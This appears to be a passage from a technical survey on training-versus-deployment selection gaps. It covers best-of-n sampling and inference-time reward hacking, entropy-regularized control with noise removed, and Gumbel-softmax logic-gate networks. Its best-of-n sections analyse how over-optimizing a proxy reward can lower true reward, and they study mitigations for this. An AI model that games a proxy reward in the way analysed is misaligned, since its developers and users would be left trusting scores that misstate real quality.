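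The calculation assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that several earlier papers treated the formula as exact, although it is an upper bound. The paper's example has three responses with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At n = 10, the formula gives 1.40, but the actual divergence is 1.23.

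Hard best-of-n gets an average proxy reward of 0.42 in this example. The tilted distribution gets the same average with a divergence of 0.76, the smallest possible for that average. Hard best-of-n therefore diverges further from the reference model than that reward requires.

Softness also puts a ceiling on the divergence. For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n has a divergence of at most

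log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−βR)) )

which stays below βR however large n becomes. With R = 1 and β = 2, the ceiling is 2. The formula for hard best-of-n passes 2 at n = 20 and keeps growing.

For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence of the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(β/2)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 with this bound takes 28 candidates at β = 1, about 3,700 at β = 5 and about 550,000 at β = 10. A larger β requires more candidates because it concentrates the tilted distribution on high-reward responses, which may be too rare to appear in a small pool.

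The paper also argues that the 1/n rate can't be improved in general. For a finite set of responses and a fixed β, however, the divergence eventually shrinks as 1/n², because the error in each probability shrinks as 1/n and the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that error. For example, with two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, β = 1 and n = 100, the tilted distribution returns the better response 73.11% of the time and soft best-of-n returns it 72.92% of the time. The divergence is less than 0.00001, compared with the bound of 0.0027. Average reward still approaches its limit at the slower 1/n rate.

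Hard selection can approximate the tilted distribution if the number of candidates is random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and returns the one with the highest score. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson diverges from the reference model by at most 0.007 more than the tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward does.

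### Regret bounds

Divergence says nothing about whether the selected responses are good. For that, Aminian and colleagues bound the regret, which is the true reward of the best possible policy minus the average true reward that the selection rule earns. Their bound for hard best-of-n is

√ε(∞) · (√C₁ + √C₂) + 2R · √(½ log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n))

C₁ is one divided by the probability that the reference model writes a response with the highest possible proxy score, and C₂ is the same for the true reward. The first term reflects errors in the proxy, and the second reflects the limited pool and vanishes as n grows.

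For soft best-of-n, ε(β) replaces ε(∞) and the bound gains a third term, log(C₂)/β, which is the price of not always taking the top candidate. The error measure is

ε(β) = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · (true reward − proxy reward)²)]

with the average taken over the reference model's responses. It rises from the mean squared error at β = 0 to the largest squared error at infinite β.

The bounds therefore favour soft selection when the proxy is usually accurate but badly wrong on a few responses, because ε(β) can then be much smaller than ε(∞). They favour hard selection when the proxy is accurate everywhere or its errors are all of similar size, because soft selection then adds the third term and reduces the first little or not at all.

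A selection rule can have a lower upper bound on regret than another rule and still have higher actual regret. Suppose a quarter of all responses have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The proxy is correct except on 1% of responses, whose true reward is 0 but which it scores at 0.2. With unlimited candidates and β = 5, the upper bound on regret is 0.80 for hard selection and 0.36 for soft selection. Hard selection always returns a response with a true reward of 1, so its actual regret is zero, while soft selection sometimes returns one with a true reward of 0 and has an actual regret of 0.02.

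The bound for hard selection is loose here. With unlimited candidates, hard selection returns a response with the highest proxy score. That response can fall short of the best one by at most twice the proxy's largest error, which already limits the regret to 0.40.

### When true reward has a single turning point

Khalaf and colleagues prove that true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A rise followed by a fall is the usual picture of reward hacking.

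A simple case shows this pattern. Let the proxy score x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the true reward be x − x^12. True reward rises with the proxy up to about the 80th percentile, where it reaches 0.73, and then falls to zero at the top. Averaging it over the winner's density n·x^(n−1) gives

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 12)

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
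| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The selection gap relative to a single draw is +0.13 at n = 3, zero at n = 12 and −0.30 at n = 80. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it does not reveal this change from positive to negative.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for every bounded true reward, which is too broad. Adding x^1000 to the true reward in the example changes that reward only near the very top of the proxy's range. The true reward from best-of-n is then 0.55 at n = 4, 0.19 near n = 100 and 0.91 at n = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. Their proof relies on another theorem, which limits how often a weighted average of a fixed function can change sign as the weights change, but the function in their proof also changes with n.

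Gui and colleagues prove a version with the missing condition. If Q(x) is the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile x, the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q has. In their proof, an extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best. The chance that all n existing candidates lie below percentile x and the new one lies above it is x^n·(1 − x), and the expected gain is the integral over x of the slope of Q times this chance. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top percentiles. If Q rises and then falls, this shifts weight from the rising part to the falling part, so once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one helps either.

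This gives a practical stopping rule when Q has a single peak, but a test with a limited pool can't establish that it does. Gui and colleagues show that a change confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking alters the best-of-n result by at most nδ times the range of the reward. Defects or improvements in the top 0.01% are therefore almost undetectable at n = 100. Averaging over prompts can also add turning points, for instance when easy prompts peak at a small n and hard ones at a large n.

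Soft selection from a very large pool behaves similarly as β rises. Khalaf and colleagues show that the turning point comes where the covariance between proxy reward and true reward, among the responses the rule selects, reaches zero. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, uses this condition and the matching one for n. The same covariance gives the effect of raising β in a fixed pool. In the three-candidate pool whose top candidate is worth 0.2, the covariance is negative at every β, so a random pick did best.

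With the true reward x − x^12 and 80 candidates, soft selection at β = 4 yields about 0.53, compared with 0.12 for hard selection. Soft selection makes a large pool much safer in this example, but hard selection from only three candidates yields slightly more, 0.55, and takes less compute.

### Where the downturn comes from

Simple random errors can cause the fall at high proxy scores. Gui and colleagues suppose that the proxy equals a bounded true reward plus an independent error. A very high score can then come from a good response or a large error.

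If the errors follow a normal distribution, huge errors are so rare that a very high score is more likely to come from a good response, and best-of-n keeps improving towards the highest true reward as n grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink only exponentially, true reward levels off above the average for a single draw. If the tails are heavier still, as in a Student t distribution, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. True reward under best-of-n then falls back to the single-draw average as n grows, so any improvement at moderate n is temporary.

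Even normally distributed errors can cause a decline if they are more widely spread for bad responses than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider answers that are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-n improves at first, because a right answer usually outscores a wrong one. As n becomes large, the wider spread makes the highest score increasingly likely to belong to a wrong answer, and accuracy falls to zero. The log-odds that an answer is right are then a downward-opening parabola in the score, so Gui and colleagues' condition holds and accuracy changes direction only once.

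Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at around

n ≈ exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

This is a rough crossover point, not the best n. Suppose the mean scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1, and right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. So a modest change in how widely the reward model's scores for wrong answers vary can determine whether hacking appears in an ordinary pool or only in a very large one.

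### Coverage and a pessimistic alternative

These results assume a particular relation between proxy and true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a selection rule can guarantee when only the proxy's average error is known. They write ε for the proxy's root mean squared error over the reference model's responses.

The same ε can describe frequent small errors or rare large ones. An ε of 0.01 may mean an error of 0.1 on 1% of responses, or an error of 1 on 0.01% of them. A pool of 100 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the first kind, and a pool of 10,000 has the same chance of containing at least one of the second. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely as a single draw does, so the mean squared error among returned responses can be as large as nε², and the average error as large as √n·ε.

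A small pool has the opposite weakness, since it may contain no good response. Huang and colleagues measure this with coverage, which compares the reference model π with a better policy π*:

C = E[π*(y)/π(y)]

where y comes from π*. If π* always gives one response that the reference model writes 1% of the time, C is 100.

They prove that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall from π* below ¼·√C·ε. For best-of-n, leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the reward, the guaranteed shortfall is

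C/n + √n·ε

The first term falls with n and the second rises. They balance at n ≈ (C/ε)^(2/3), where the shortfall is about C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). With C near 1 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is roughly 0.046, while the limit for all rules is of order 0.01. Huang and colleagues also show that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n falls short by about ε^(2/3), so someone who knows only C and ε can't choose an n that guarantees a better rate.

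Best-of-n does better when the largest value of π*(y)/π(y) is small, not just the average. If π* makes nearly all its responses about as likely as π does but spends 0.1% of its probability on responses that it makes 1,000 times as likely, the average is about 2 and the maximum is 1,000. When the maximum is small, a well-chosen n brings the shortfall close to the limit for all rules. In right-or-wrong tasks, for example, the average and the maximum are equal, because restricting the reference model to correct answers raises the probability of each one by the same factor.

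For other cases, Huang and colleagues propose a rule that they call inference-time pessimism. It aims to return each response with probability

π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/α)

α sets the strength of the caution, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule never returns a response that scores below the cutoff. Above the cutoff, a response's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas in soft best-of-n it grows exponentially. The algorithm draws one batch of responses to estimate λ. It then goes through a second batch, accepting each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

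With α ≈ ε/√C, the shortfall is at most about √C·ε, which matches, up to a constant factor, the limit for all rules. The guarantee requires a large enough pool, but enlarging the pool further doesn't weaken it. True reward may still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. Setting α well requires estimates of C and ε, which developers may not have.

This rule is soft, but not every soft rule has its guarantee. An exponential weight can make a response up to exp(βR) times as likely as it is under the reference model, while the linear weight allows a factor of only about R/α. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the tilted distribution can fail to meet the guarantee whatever the value of β. Drawing more candidates would not fix this for soft best-of-n, because it only brings the method closer to the tilted distribution.

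Suppose the three candidates in the pool are the whole reference distribution and are equally likely. With α = 0.2, the rule has a cutoff of 0.65 and picks them with probabilities of 58%, 42% and zero. Its expected value is 0.45 when the top candidate is worth 0.2, and 0.86 when it is worth 0.9. Both results are slightly better than those of soft selection at β = 5, because the rule never picks the lowest-scoring candidate.

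### Whether best-of-n is suboptimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring win rate instead of average true reward. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) Win rate is the probability that the returned response beats a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting half. They use it because people usually train and test reward models with pairwise comparisons, which show which response is better but not by how much.

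They also measure the proxy's error by how often it ranks a random pair of responses wrongly. This fits best-of-n better than squared error does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its squared error may be large, but it ranks every pair correctly, so best-of-n with this proxy can't make true reward decline.

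Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most about n·e plus a term for the part of that policy that n draws can't reproduce. Here e is the pairwise error, and the bound leaves out constants and logarithms. They also prove that any selection rule faces the same trade-off in the worst case, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

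The two papers are consistent, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. The difficult cases for average reward depend on rare responses with very high true reward, and missing those responses barely changes the win rate. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of average reward.

The n·e term still grows with n, so best-of-n can hack the reward under this measure too. Their remedy is to draw n responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by proxy score. The guarantee then contains M·e instead of n·e, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n, so a larger pool improves the guarantee. They also prove that the win-rate shortfall of Huang and colleagues' rule can exceed this rule's by an arbitrarily large factor.

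When the true reward is x − x^12 and the pool is very large, a random response from the top half averages a true reward of 0.60, more than hard best-of-n achieves at any n. A random response from the top 1/80 averages only 0.07. The remedy makes a large n safe, but someone still has to choose M, and too large an M causes the same failure as too large an n.

Which conclusion applies depends on how much harm a bad response can do. A win rate counts a slightly worse response and a disastrous one as the same single loss, which is suitable for comparing writing styles. When a few very bad responses do most of the harm, average true reward is the better measure, and the argument against best-of-n still holds.

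## Simulated control tasks with the randomness switched off

In a simulated control task, researchers can train a controller with random noise in its actions, then run it again without the noise. Removing the noise makes the controller more precise, but it cannot correct a controller whose actions centre on the wrong values.

### Testing the mean action

A robot controller chooses continuous quantities, such as the torque on each joint. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that a policy can't learn a separate probability for every possible torque, because there are infinitely many. Instead, the policy usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The controller samples each action from that distribution during training and uses the mean during testing.

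For example, with a mean torque of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about two-thirds of the torques in training fall between −0.1 and 0.5. In the test, the joint always receives 0.2. The mean of a normal distribution is also its peak, so using the mean action in the test is the continuous form of hard selection.

The match is not exact for algorithms that pass the sampled number through a squashing function (the hyperbolic tangent) to keep actions between −1 and 1. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation before squashing exceeds about 0.71, the squashed distribution has two peaks. The "mean action" lies in the dip between them, so it is less likely than the actions on either side.

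*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* describes switching off the noise as common practice, as seen in standard software libraries and benchmarks. Controllers that act randomly often fail to meet reliability, safety and traceability standards in vehicles and industrial plants.

Some methods can do without noise in training too. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) computes gradients through the simulated physics. It also removed the policy's noise from training, kept the other settings, and got similar results overall. A simulated humanoid did better, and a four-legged robot did slightly worse because one of five runs ended with a poor policy. This experiment tests whether training needs noise and does not measure a selection gap.

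### A task in which the entropy bonus misleads

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) compares two widely used algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). SAC includes an entropy bonus in the values it learns from. PPO, which had no entropy bonus in these experiments, raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and limits the size of each update.

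The smallest task has two steps, and each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other first action leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, but any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is therefore to enter the good state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

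SAC learned the opposite first action, for the reason that the earlier two-branch example illustrates: the bad state has more acceptable actions and so earns a larger entropy bonus. For actions spread evenly over a range of width w, the entropy is log w, which is negative for widths below one. With an entropy weight τ of 1, the soft values before discounting are

good state: 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61

bad state: −1 + ln 2 = −0.31

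After discounting by 0.99, the two values are −0.603 and −0.304. The bad state's range is ten times as wide, which adds τ ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to its value, slightly more than the two-point difference in reward. The preference would reverse if τ were below about 0.87.

An exactly optimal soft policy would enter the bad state 57% of the time. When sampled, it would earn about −0.15 on average, ignoring the discount. Its most likely first actions all lead to the bad state, so hard selection would earn −1, a selection gap of −0.85.

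The policy SAC learned did worse than this when sampled. Its first action was centred on the middle of the wrong half, and almost every run ended in the bad state, so switching off the noise would change little. PPO's first action was centred in the correct half.

SAC had nevertheless learned what to do in the good state. Its action there had a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.027, well inside the safe range. Sampled actions fall outside that range about 0.06% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.987, while the mean action always earns 1. So removing the noise would help slightly in a state the controller almost never reaches.

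Zhang and colleagues also prove that such traps can exist in any task with continuous actions. They insert an extra state before each possible next state. In the extra state, one range of actions continues the original task and another ends it. By adjusting the widths of these ranges and the final reward, they can give the extra state any soft value. This lets them make the soft-optimal policy choose any distribution of actions at the preceding state without changing the policy that maximizes reward alone. With traps throughout the task, the soft-optimal policy gets as little reward as the worst policy in the original task. They prove only that bad cases exist for a given entropy weight, not that such cases are common.

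### Where entropy hurt and where it helped

The larger experiments cover six simulated tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot with eight joints. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, going around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop.

The drone task shows the effect of requiring precise control. In a simplified version, the controller set only the total thrust and the forward tilt, and SAC learned to fly. When the controller had to set all four rotor speeds, SAC failed every time, while PPO succeeded from the same starting conditions.

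To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value estimate on SAC's data, without the entropy bonus. In one state, the vehicle was about to leave its path. The estimate with the bonus was higher for steering further away, while the plain estimate was higher for braking and steering back, as PPO had learned to do. In the drone task, the mean action of SAC's policy gave too little thrust to hold the drone up. The mean action was wrong in both cases, so testing without noise would not have corrected it.

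SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, including how they reuse old data, so a modified version of SAC gives better evidence of entropy's effect. It trains both value estimates and switches to the plain one in states where the two disagree strongly. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Vehicle | Drone | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
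| SAC, entropy weight 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatically tuned weight | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC, bonus dropped where estimates disagree | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Dropping the bonus selectively roughly halved the drone's shortfall and made its results more consistent. The vehicle also improved on average, but its scores varied too widely to be sure by how much. Automatic tuning, which applies one weight to every state, helped the vehicle but hurt the drone. Zhang and colleagues present the selective version as a test of their explanation, since comparing the two estimates across all actions is impractical when actions have many dimensions.

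The bonus helped where the obvious action led to a dead end. In the wall task, the controller earns reward for moving towards a goal directly behind a wall. It gets another 500 for reaching the goal and loses 200 for hitting the wall. PPO moved to a spot in front of the wall and stayed there as its noise shrank, while SAC found the way around. Both algorithms learned to swing the two-link arm upright, but only SAC learned the torque that stopped it from falling again. Under SAC, the hopping robot leaned forward, which looked worse than a stable pose at the time but later led to better hopping.

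A good mean action may therefore depend on noise that the deployed controller no longer uses. Zhang and colleagues compare training algorithms and don't report whether their scores come from mean or sampled actions, so these comparisons don't show how much switching to mean actions at deployment contributes.

### Removing noise under a safety limit

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* directly measures what changes when a controller's randomness is switched off. Its controllers are trained to maximize reward while keeping an average cost, such as energy use, below a limit. Training penalizes the cost and increases the penalty while the limit is exceeded. This cost is measured with the noisy controller, so training does not check whether the controller also meets the limit without noise.

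The study uses two kinds of noise. Per-step noise changes each action separately. Per-episode noise changes the controller's parameters once, at the start of a run, and the controller then acts without randomness until the run ends. Deployment removes either kind and keeps the learned parameters. Because only the noise changes, any difference in return or cost beyond chance variation between runs is an effect of removing it.

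The main test used a simulated swimmer and a one-legged hopper, with a penalty for the energy used for control. The controllers were linear functions of the robot's state, and each run lasted 100 steps. Training used noise variances of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with five repetitions, and the comparison averaged over the last 100 versions of each controller.

The change in cost grew with the noise variance for both per-step and per-episode noise. The change in return also grew with the variance under per-step noise, but under per-episode noise it grew only where the controller had learned to perform reasonably well. Per-step noise made training more erratic, and large per-episode noise could keep the controller from learning much. A controller that performs poorly both with and without noise can have a small selection gap, so the gap is informative only alongside the return.

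Energy penalties are one simple reason the difference grows. If the penalty is the square of a force with mean a, noise of variance σ² raises the average penalty from a² to a² + σ², and switching off the noise removes the extra σ². Over 100 steps, a variance of 0.01 adds 1 to the total and a variance of 1 adds 100, not counting any effect of the noise on the robot's movement.

Controllers run without noise met the cost limit in one task but not in another. In a simple linear control problem with a cost limit of 0.9, removing per-step noise lowered the cost markedly, and the resulting controllers consistently met the limit. They also stayed below a stricter limit of 0.2 in a second experiment. Removing per-episode noise from this problem changed almost nothing. In a simulated robot task with a limit of 1,000, the noiseless controllers still exceeded the limit, but by less than the noisy ones,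 especially when the noise removed was per-episode.

The study reports that, for the swimmer and hopper, some intermediate noise level gave the best noiseless return while keeping the cost below its limit. Some controllers that met the limit with noise may still have exceeded it without noise. Removing the noise changed the cost more when the training noise was larger, so at higher noise levels, narrowly meeting the limit in training was weaker evidence that the deployed controller would meet it.

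A policy can also meet a limit only because of its noise. Suppose a vehicle hits a narrow obstacle whenever its steering is within 0.1 of straight ahead. If its mean steering is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, it hits the obstacle 8% of the time, which satisfies a limit of 10%. Without noise, it hits the obstacle every time. The theorem on action noise rules out such a jump only when small changes in an action have small effects. Engineers therefore need to check again that the policy meets its limits after they switch off the noise, even if switching it off usually lowers energy use.

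### From forces to tokens

Most of these tasks have continuous actions, and the mean action is close to many of the actions the controller tried in training. Tokens can't be averaged in this way, because nothing lies halfway between "yes" and "no". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deterministic policies can be efficient in robotics, while random ones remain central in language modelling.

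The constrained study has one task with discrete actions, a small walled grid in which the controller chooses moves through a softmax. Removing the randomness barely changed return or cost. That would be expected if training had already put most of the probability on one move in each position. The controller had 196 parameters, one for each combination of position and move, so unlike a language model it could set each choice separately. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how greedy decoding affects a language model's accuracy, repetition or refusals.

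## Experiments with Gumbel-softmax and other continuous relaxations

A continuous relaxation replaces a discrete choice with a weighted average of the numbers that represent the options, which gives training a gradient. Networks trained on these averages often lose accuracy when they have to use single options, especially if training left many choices undecided. Selecting single options during training removes most or all of this drop, but it doesn't always produce the most accurate network.

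### From a random draw to a gradient

Suppose a network must draw one of several options with probabilities p(i). The Gumbel-max trick, which takes the argmax of log p(i) plus Gumbel noise g(i), puts all the randomness in noise that doesn't depend on the network's weights. The argmax still blocks the gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison and colleagues independently replaced the argmax with a softmax:

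y(i) = exp((log p(i) + g(i))/T) / Σ exp((log p(j) + g(j))/T)

For any fixed noise, the weights y(i) change smoothly with the scores. The network uses the average of the options weighted by y(i), and the gradient can pass back through these weights.

If three options have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and their noise values are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, the noisy scores are −0.72, −0.20 and −1.50, so the second option is selected. At T = 1, the Gumbel-softmax gives the three options weights of 0.32, 0.53 and 0.15. At T = 0.1, it gives the second option 99.4% of the weight.

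*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) writes the straight-through estimator, which pairs a hard choice with the soft choice's gradient, as a single formula:

output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

The stopgrad function returns its input unchanged but has zero gradient. The two soft terms cancel in the output, leaving the hard choice, and only the first soft term contributes a gradient. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* uses the plain argmax as the hard choice. Jang and colleagues add Gumbel noise before taking the argmax, so their hard choice is a random draw.

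### Close approximations and usable gradients

A lower temperature T brings the mixture closer to a single option but makes the gradient vary more between draws. With two options, the slope of an option's weight y with respect to its score is y(1 − y)/T. At low temperatures this is almost zero on most draws, but it reaches 1/(4T) when the noisy scores tie. If the options are equally likely, the average slope stays near 0.25 as T falls, while its standard deviation rises from about 0.6 at T = 0.1 to 2.0 at T = 0.01. Training then needs many more draws to estimate the gradient's direction reliably. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. In their image-generation experiment, T falls from 1 to 0.5.

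Raising the temperature T gives a steadier gradient, but for the wrong objective, because it improves the mixture instead of the single options. This bias disappears as T approaches zero for the Gumbel-softmax, but it may remain for the straight-through estimator. Let f(y) be the loss when the first of two options has weight y. The true gradient is proportional to f(1) − f(0), but at low temperatures the straight-through estimator effectively replaces this difference with the average of the slopes of f at 0 and 1. The average equals the difference if f is quadratic. If f(y) = y³, the difference is 1 and the average slope is 1.5, so the gradient is 50% too large however low T is.

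This reconciles two descriptions that seem to conflict. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) associates low temperatures with low bias and high variance, while *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) shows that the straight-through bias doesn't vanish as T goes to zero. The bias can be small for a smooth loss without approaching zero.

### What training and deployment compute with

A network trained on hard random draws rather than mixtures has always used single options, so switching to argmax removes only the variation between draws. If it keeps drawing randomly in use, there is no selection gap, because the selection rule stays the same.

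However, using the same selection rule in training and testing does not guarantee a good result. Jang and colleagues tested their image models with hard random draws. The straight-through version had also trained on hard draws, while the Gumbel-softmax version had trained on mixtures. With ten-way choices inside the model, the Gumbel-softmax version still had the lower test loss, 101.5 against 107.8, apparently because its better gradients outweighed the mismatch between training and testing.

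Soft selection in training, by contrast, hurt *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), a system that converts human movement into 512 discrete codes. The system normally trains on hard random draws and runs with argmax. Removing the straight-through step and training on mixtures raised the final reconstruction loss from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 of the 512 codes unused.

### Logic gates and the size of the gap

Logic-gate networks provide the most detailed measurements. Each neuron takes two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or OR. The finished network runs very efficiently because its hidden layers need no floating-point arithmetic. During training, each neuron outputs a softmax-weighted average of all 16 gates, with each gate replaced by a smooth formula (for example, a·b for AND). At deployment, the neuron keeps only the gate with the highest weight.

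*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compares this standard method with one that draws a single gate per neuron, using Gumbel noise and the straight-through estimator. The main networks had 12 layers of 256,000 neurons and were trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper reports that switching to single gates can lower a standard network's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and that the Gumbel method reduces this drop by 98%. The Gumbel method also reached the standard network's best deployed accuracy 4.5 times faster.

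The gap depends heavily on the task and the network. In a smaller standard network with six layers, switching from the mixture to single gates lowered CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 52.0% to 50.7%, but accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell only from 98.3% to 98.2%. Both versions scored 100% on the CIFAR-10 training images, so checking only the training data would not have revealed the gap. Deeper standard networks had larger gaps, which took longer to shrink during training.

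Part of the gap in deep networks may come from unfinished training. After training, 49.8% of the neurons in the 12-layer standard network still had gate weights about as spread out as at their random start. For these neurons, the highest weight is weak evidence of which gate is useful. The Gumbel version had no such neurons. The standard network was also still improving when it reached the 48-hour training limit, so its gap might have shrunk further with more time.

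### The curvature explanation

Yousefi and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the Gumbel noise. They argue that it leads training towards flat regions of the loss, where changing the gate weights makes little difference, so replacing a mixture with its top gate should do less damage.

Let L be the loss as a function of the softmax weights. Adding noise g to the scores z and dividing by T shifts the input of the softmax by g/T. Expanding the loss around z/T and averaging over the noise gives

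average noisy loss ≈ L(softmax(z/T)) + (π²/(12T²)) · tr(H)

Here π is the usual constant, and tr(H) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the softmax inputs. The first-order term is zero because the noise shifts all scores by the same amount on average, which leaves a softmax unchanged. The second-order term comes from the variance of Gumbel noise, which is π²/6. Minimizing the noisy loss therefore also penalizes curvature, and more strongly at low temperatures.

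Their measurements support part of this account. The estimated curvature fell as T fell. In an ablation, noise alone changed the gap even when the network computed with mixtures. Adding the straight-through step reduced the gap further but slowed learning somewhat.

But the approximation holds when g/T is small, so it is least reliable at the low temperatures where the predicted effect is largest. It also describes a noisy mixture, whereas the full method computes with one gate. The coefficient of the curvature term falls from about 8,200 at T = 0.01 to about 0.2 at T = 2, yet the gap was small across that range. If curvature were the main cause, the gap should have been noticeably larger at T = 2.

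### Separating the noise from the hard choice

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, tested the noise and the hard selection separately, using six-layer networks on binarized MNIST. The table gives the largest accuracy loss, in percentage points, from switching to argmax at T = 2.

| What training computes with | Without Gumbel noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of gates | 24 | 40 |
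| One gate | 0 | 1 |

Adding noise raised the mixture's gap from 24 to 40 points, while training without noise left no gap when each neuron used one gate. Kim concludes that the hard choice closes the gap. With one gate per neuron, though, the gap is zero by definition, because the noiseless network computes the same thing in training and in use. The increase with noise doesn't refute the curvature argument, which predicts almost no benefit at T = 2. The experiment does show that noise isn't necessary to close the gap, or sufficient at this temperature.

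Kim's explanation is that a mixture lets a neuron average several gates instead of committing to one. With half its weight on a gate that always outputs 0 and half on a gate that always outputs 1, the neuron outputs 0.5, which may lower the training loss but which no single gate can produce from binary inputs. A neuron that uses one gate at a time has to learn a gate that works by itself.

The hard choice also makes the gap independent of temperature, because T then affects only the gradient. Kim uses this in a method called CAGE, which keeps T high while a neuron's selection is uncertain and lowers it as the selection becomes more certain. Networks with CAGE and no noise reached over 98% accuracy on MNIST and over 58% on CIFAR-10, with no selection gap at any temperature. Without CAGE, the accuracy of networks trained on noisy hard draws fell from about 98% to about 50% at low temperatures.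 Yousefi and colleagues found a much smaller drop on CIFAR-10, where final accuracy was 57.5% at T = 1 and 54.6% at T = 0.01.

### Gradients that cancel

Undecided neurons may also result from weak gradients. Each of the 16 gates has an opposite, which outputs 1 wherever the gate outputs 0. If all 16 have equal weight, each gate and its opposite average to 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are, and no gradient passes through it to earlier layers.

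Kim (2026), in *Fitting Multilinear Polynomials for Logic Gate Networks*, estimates that with typical random starting weights, each layer passes on at most about 72% of the gradient, so less than 2% would remain after 12 layers. In experiments, deepening a standard network to 12 layers lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 37.3 points. A neuron that uses one gate at a time avoids the cancellation between gates' gradients, which offers an explanation for the success of hard draws that doesn't involve curvature.

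Kim also proposes a soft method that describes each neuron with four numbers instead of 16. It lost only 0.5 points at 12 layers, and switching it to single gates lowered its score by at most 0.2 points on the main datasets. A mixture can therefore have a small gap if its neurons settle on single gates during training. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the discretization errors to the way standard networks describe their gates, and its four-number version needed 8.5 times fewer training steps.

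Training time may account for some of the difference between studies. Kim's main CIFAR-10 runs lasted 50,000 steps, while the 12-layer standard networks in *Mind the Gap* trained for about 1.4 million steps in 48 hours. Weak gradients would do more harm in the shorter runs.

### Confident neurons and poor choices

A network can fail under argmax even when every neuron puts almost all its weight on one gate. Gerlach (2026) proves this with a simple construction in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. The network has 1,000 neurons, and its answer is right when exactly ten of them output 1. Each neuron gives 99% of its weight to the gate that always outputs 0 and 1% to the gate that always outputs 1. In the soft network, each neuron therefore outputs 0.01, and the total is ten, which is correct. Argmax selects the gate that always outputs 0 for every neuron, so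 the total becomes zero and the answer is wrong.

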